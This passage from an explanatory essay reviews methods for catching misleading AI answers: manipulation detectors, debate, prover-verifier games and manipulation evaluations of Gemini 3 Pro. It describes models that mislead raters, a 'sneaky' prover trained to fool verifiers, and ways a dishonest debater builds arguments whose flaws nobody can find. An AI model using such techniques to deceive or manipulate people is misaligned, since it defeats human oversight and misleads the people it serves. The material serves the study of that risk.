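4. The first system trains again, this time against people who have the detectors, so it has to look for techniques that the detectors miss.

Flagging is most useful for persuasion techniques that work equally well for true and false claims. Developers would want to keep arguments that persuade people mainly when true, such as a calculation people can check themselves.

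One objection is that this would create a list of effective ways to manipulate people, which fraudsters and political campaigns would want. Critics compare it to research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. People might also learn to use the techniques faster than others learn to resist them. Supporters can reply that developers of very persuasive systems will discover some of these techniques anyway. Whether that justifies looking for them depends on how well the developer can keep them secret.

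The detectors may also be less helpful than they sound. Suppose a technique is three times as common when an AI is misleading someone as when it isn't. If 1 answer in 1,000 is misleading, finding the technique in an answer raises the chance that it is misleading to only about 3 in 1,000. A model trained to avoid the known techniques might also learn unlisted ones, much as the booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' study stopped lying about bookings and started talking people out of their trips.

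### Debate between two models

If a reader can't find the flaw in an answer, another AI might be able to point it out. AI safety researchers proposed a method called debate in 2018, in which two models argue for different answers and a human judge decides which answer is right. They hoped that defending a false claim would be harder than exposing one.

Early tests of debate with human judges were encouraging. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read, and the judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time. When the judges instead heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time, they were right 74 per cent of the time. In a similar experiment with language models as debaters, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) reported that human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60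 per cent for people who had only the question.

In these experiments, a single adviser was a particularly bad source because it was wrong so often. Real assistants are usually right, so people have a better reason to defer to them. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic case with 192 people and an older version of GPT-4 that was right on 75 per cent of the questions. Participants knew the model was usually but not always right. Half read its arguments for both answers before talking to it, and the other half just talked to it.

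Seeing both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. If a model is right three times out of four, a one-point loss in accuracy on the questions it gets right would cancel out a three-point gain on those it gets wrong. A defence that makes people question their assistant can therefore help them catch more errors without improving their overall accuracy.

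In a further study by Recchia and colleagues, people checked the model's answers by searching online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when they were wrong. This is worrying because people usually recommend looking things up as a remedy.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake.

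One example is RSA-2048, an enormous number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can pick a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it, so it has none at all. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, and so can't show the judge where the flaw is.

For less mathematical questions, the dishonest debater can do this repeatedly. They choose a relevant claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They assume it is true and move on to another. If their answer is wrong and they make ten such claims, all independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 1 in 1,000. About five will be false, but nobody knows which five, and the ten claims together can support almost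 any conclusion.

The judge can't reject an argument just because it is long, since correct arguments can be equally long. Even if a judge is 99 per cent sure of each of 100 independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 per cent. If one of the 100 steps is wrong, checking one at random will miss it 99 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano had no general solution, and concluded that debate may only be reliable for arguments that are short enough to search for errors, or that would still hold despite a few errors.

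They did find a partial answer to innuendo. In their early debates, a dishonest debater could make several true claims with a misleading implication. The opponent had to challenge one of the claims, and the challenge would fail because each claim was true. They then let debaters also argue about whether the claims supported the answer. In the sales case, the opponent could accept both sentences about Dana and argue that they don't show why the customers left. This works as long as the opponent has read the customers' emails.

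Debate also needs a judge who cares which answer is right. If the manager enjoys hearing that the website theory was brilliant, an opponent who says otherwise may just seem rude.

### Training models to give checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems, using a method called a prover–verifier game. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether solutions were correct. A larger model, the prover, then learned to write solutions in one of two roles, helpful or sneaky. It earned a reward when the verifier accepted a correct solution in the helpful role or a wrong one in the sneaky role. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

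As training progressed, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The same process therefore also produced a model that was better at fooling them, which is not a problem if the developer only ever releases the helpful prover.

The verifier must be trained on problems with known answers. Mathematics has plenty of these, but few managers have a list of past sales declines with their true causes. The verifier may also become unreliable partway through training, as the judge did in Kenton and colleagues' later experiment. Success in mathematics doesn't show that the method would make a sales explanation easier to check. Even an explanation that is easy to check line by line can leave out the price rise.

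### Scoring raters against known answers

Developers can estimate raters' false positive rate by mixing in answers already known to be right or wrong, but the estimate is imprecise unless they use many test answers. If a rater accepts 12 out of 40 wrong answers, the estimate is 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 points. With 400 wrong answers, the margin is between 4 and 5 points.

Scoring raters can also discourage false confidence if the scoring rule is right. Barnes and Christiano met this problem with debaters. Suppose a claim has a 98 per cent chance of being true, and one person gives it 98 per cent while another gives it 99.99 per cent. If the person closer to the outcome wins, the overconfident person wins 98 per cent of the time. A logarithmic score fixes this by awarding ln(p), where p is the probability the person gave to what turned out to be true. The honest answer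 then scores −0.10 on average and the overconfident one −0.18, because the rule heavily penalises being wrong with near certainty.

Payment for accuracy doesn't give raters abilities they lack, however. Wen and colleagues' raters had that incentive and were still misled.

If developers mark the hint about Dana as correct in the answer key because both sentences are true, raters will learn to approve of hints. Developers would have to include some answers that mislead without stating anything false, and ask raters both whether the answer was accurate and what they concluded about the cause.

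### How developers test models for manipulation

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which describes the capabilities that would require extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways likely to cause severe harm. The company judged that Gemini 3 Pro, which it released that November, had not reached the threshold.

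In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe and extend the tests behind that judgement. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. In one group, the model had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In another, it had the same kind of goal, but its instructions ruled out deception and didn't mention manipulative tactics. A third group read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to an AI.

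The researchers measured what people did as well as what they believed. For example, people could give up part of their bonus to invest in the fund they had chosen. They learned only afterwards that the fund and the investment were fictitious.

In conversations about policy, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use such tactics, compared with 8.8 per cent when it didn't. Yet the model often had similar effects on people with and without those instructions, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to estimate how much a model changes people's minds, which agrees with what Shen and colleagues found.

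The model influenced people most on investments and least on health, where they found it repetitive and less knowledgeable. On the health questions, the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing views less than the cards did. People in India responded differently from those in the UK and US on most measures, so results from one country may not apply in another.

These tests are much better than asking a model whether it would manipulate anyone, but they would miss a lot of what the sales answers do. The researchers counted eight tactics, including false promises, invented urgency and pressure to conform, but not flattery or empty explanations. An automated judge looking for attacks on other people could easily miss a polite hint about Dana. The measures of influence also count people who changed their minds for good reasons.

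A more important gap is that both versions of the model had a covert goal. The experiment shows what Gemini 3 Pro can do when someone wants it to persuade people, which is what developers need to know to apply a threshold for misuse. It doesn't show whether training on ratings has made the model's ordinary answers more misleading. To find that out, developers would need to compare the model before and after that training, as Wen and colleagues did, without giving it a hidden goal.
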